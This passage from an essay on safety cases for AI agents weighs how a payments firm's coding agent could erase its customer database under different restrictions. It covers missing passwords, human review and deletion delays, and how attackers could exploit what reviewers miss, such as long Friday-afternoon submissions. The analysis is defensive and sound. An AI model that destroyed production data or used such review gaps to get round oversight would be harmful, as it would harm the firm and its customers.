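| Password granted | 2 | No review | 4% | 7.7% |
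| Reviewer removed | 2 | No review | 4% | 7.7% |
| Delay removed | 2 | 10% | No delay | 18% |
| Model upgraded | 1 | 30% | 4% | 1.2% |
| No restrictions | 2 | No review | No delay | 86% |

The missing password has no column of its own because it forces every change through review. Granting the password makes the reviewers irrelevant, assuming the agent then sends all its changes directly. The manager who read "the agent cannot erase the customer database" could not see this. With the three claims, he would see that granting the password raises the chance of losing the database almost tenfold, to well above the firm's limit.

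The figure also depends on which password the agent has. The 7.7% assumes that the delay applies to the agent's new account. If the manager gave the agent an administrator's password instead, and administrators' deletions took effect at once, the figure would be 86%. PocketOS lost its data because Railway's 48-hour delay had a similar gap.

Removing the reviewer gives the same 7.7%, because both changes take the engineer out of the route. But an agent with the password can read the customer records directly, while one without a reviewer would have to submit a change that copied them somewhere it could read. The finance director who wants to save money on reviews therefore needs the claims about copying records as well as those about erasing them.

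When the firm upgrades the model, the first claim lapses at once, even though every restriction is still in place. The firm can't estimate the new risk from the old tests, so until it has tested the new model, it should keep the old one or find another way to reduce the risk, such as a second reviewer for any change that touches the database. In the imagined second round of tests, the new model makes half as many destructive changes, but its mistakes are harder to spot and reviewers miss 30% of them. The chance of losing the database therefore rises to 1.2%, just over the limit.

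### Is the format too long?

One sentence has become three claims and a table of six assumptions, all for one harm from one agent. If the document repeats this for twenty harms, staff may not read it, and then it can't protect anyone. Safety engineers know this problem well. Feakins and colleagues describe "paper safety", in which safety cases become bureaucratic exercises that confirm what people have already decided, and they cite a 2008 complaint about safety cases as "shelf-ware".

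The nuclear standard limits the work of analysis in several ways. Under its "graded approach", analysts put more effort into larger hazards. The U.S. Department of Energy also lets one accident represent a group of similar ones, such as the worst of several fires that call for the same controls. A smaller accident that needs different controls gets its own analysis. If an uncontrolled accident would clearly far exceed the guideline for public exposure, analysts don't have to calculate by how much.

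The payments firm can group its harms in the same way. If the delay covers erasing the whole database, deleting one table and emptying a table of its records, all three depend on the same restrictions, so one set of claims can cover them. Copying customer records needs its own set. An agent that only drafts internal meeting notes probably doesn't need the format.

Most readers need only a short version: "As deployed, the agent has about a 0.8% chance of erasing the customer database in six months. This depends on its having no production password, on human review and on the deletion delay." This version takes two sentences instead of one, and it would have been enough to warn the manager. The objection is correct that producing the evidence is costly, but most of the cost is for testing the restrictions, which the firm should do however it words the claim.

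### Where do the counterfactuals end?

No list of possible changes is complete. Someone could give the agent a password, retrain its model, connect it to a second agent or do all of these at once. Even a fixed list of restrictions has many combinations, because each restriction can be on or off. Three restrictions have eight combinations, and ten have 1,024.

Under the department's standard, nuclear analysts can also stop short of considering every operational accident. They can leave one out if physical laws rule it out, as long as the argument doesn't rely on the facility's own safety features, or if it would take many unlikely human actions or errors for which nobody would have a reason or motive. They have to consider a wide range of motives short of intent to cause harm. They can't leave out an accident just because they estimate its likelihood at less than one in a million per year.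 Where a human error could cause the accident, they should generally treat it as likely to happen at least once a century, unless they can justify a lower figure.

By this standard, the payments firm has to consider a manager who grants the password, because he has an obvious motive, but it can leave out an engineer who retrains the model to delete databases for no reason. The standard is less helpful with attackers, because they intend harm. The firm needs to describe the skills and money it expects an attacker to have, as OpenAI did for its open-weight model, and choose a grade of removal that such an attacker could manage.

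The firm could calculate the effect of removing each restriction separately and then all of them together. With ten restrictions, that takes 11 calculations instead of the 1,024 needed to cover every combination. It should also calculate the effect of removing any group of restrictions that a single event could remove, such as a filter and an approval rule that the same administrator controls.

Some changes will still be missing from the list. The firm can handle these with a default rule that any change to the agent's access, tools, model or oversight makes the claim lapse unless the safety case already covers it. Whoever wants to make a change that isn't covered then has to show that the claim would still hold, so the firm doesn't have to foresee every change.

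This will annoy engineers who make harmless changes every week. The firm can reduce the annoyance by listing kinds of change it has already found to be safe, such as giving the agent read access to public documentation. It can't eliminate it without returning to a claim that stays in force whatever changes anyone makes to the agent.

### Does the format help attackers?

Anyone who reads the third claim can see which safeguards are most worth attacking. The payments firm's version, for example, shows that reviewers miss one destructive change in ten and that the database is at risk if the on-call engineer doesn't respond.

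How much this helps depends on the safeguard. Cryptographers usually assume that attackers know everything about a system except the key. Some restrictions also hold when attackers know about them, since telling an attacker that the agent has no production password doesn't give him one. Others work less well once he knows the details. For example, if he learns that the changes reviewers miss are mostly long ones submitted on Friday afternoons, he knows what to submit and when.

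The firm can therefore keep two versions. The full version, with failure rates, test results and filter settings, goes to the owners of the assumptions and to outside reviewers under a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic already does something like this when it shares unredacted risk reports with METR. The public version lists the kinds of restriction the claims depend on but leaves out how often each fails.

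The drawback of this arrangement is that readers of the public version have to trust the reviewers about the missing numbers. Secrecy inside the firm would be more dangerous, because many of the people who could disable a safeguard are employees with ordinary reasons for doing so. The manager could grant the password because nobody had told him how much depended on it.

Even in the public version, the firm has to state that a claim depends on restrictions. If it removed that to hide its safeguards from attackers, customers and auditors would see only the original sentence, "the agent cannot erase the customer database".
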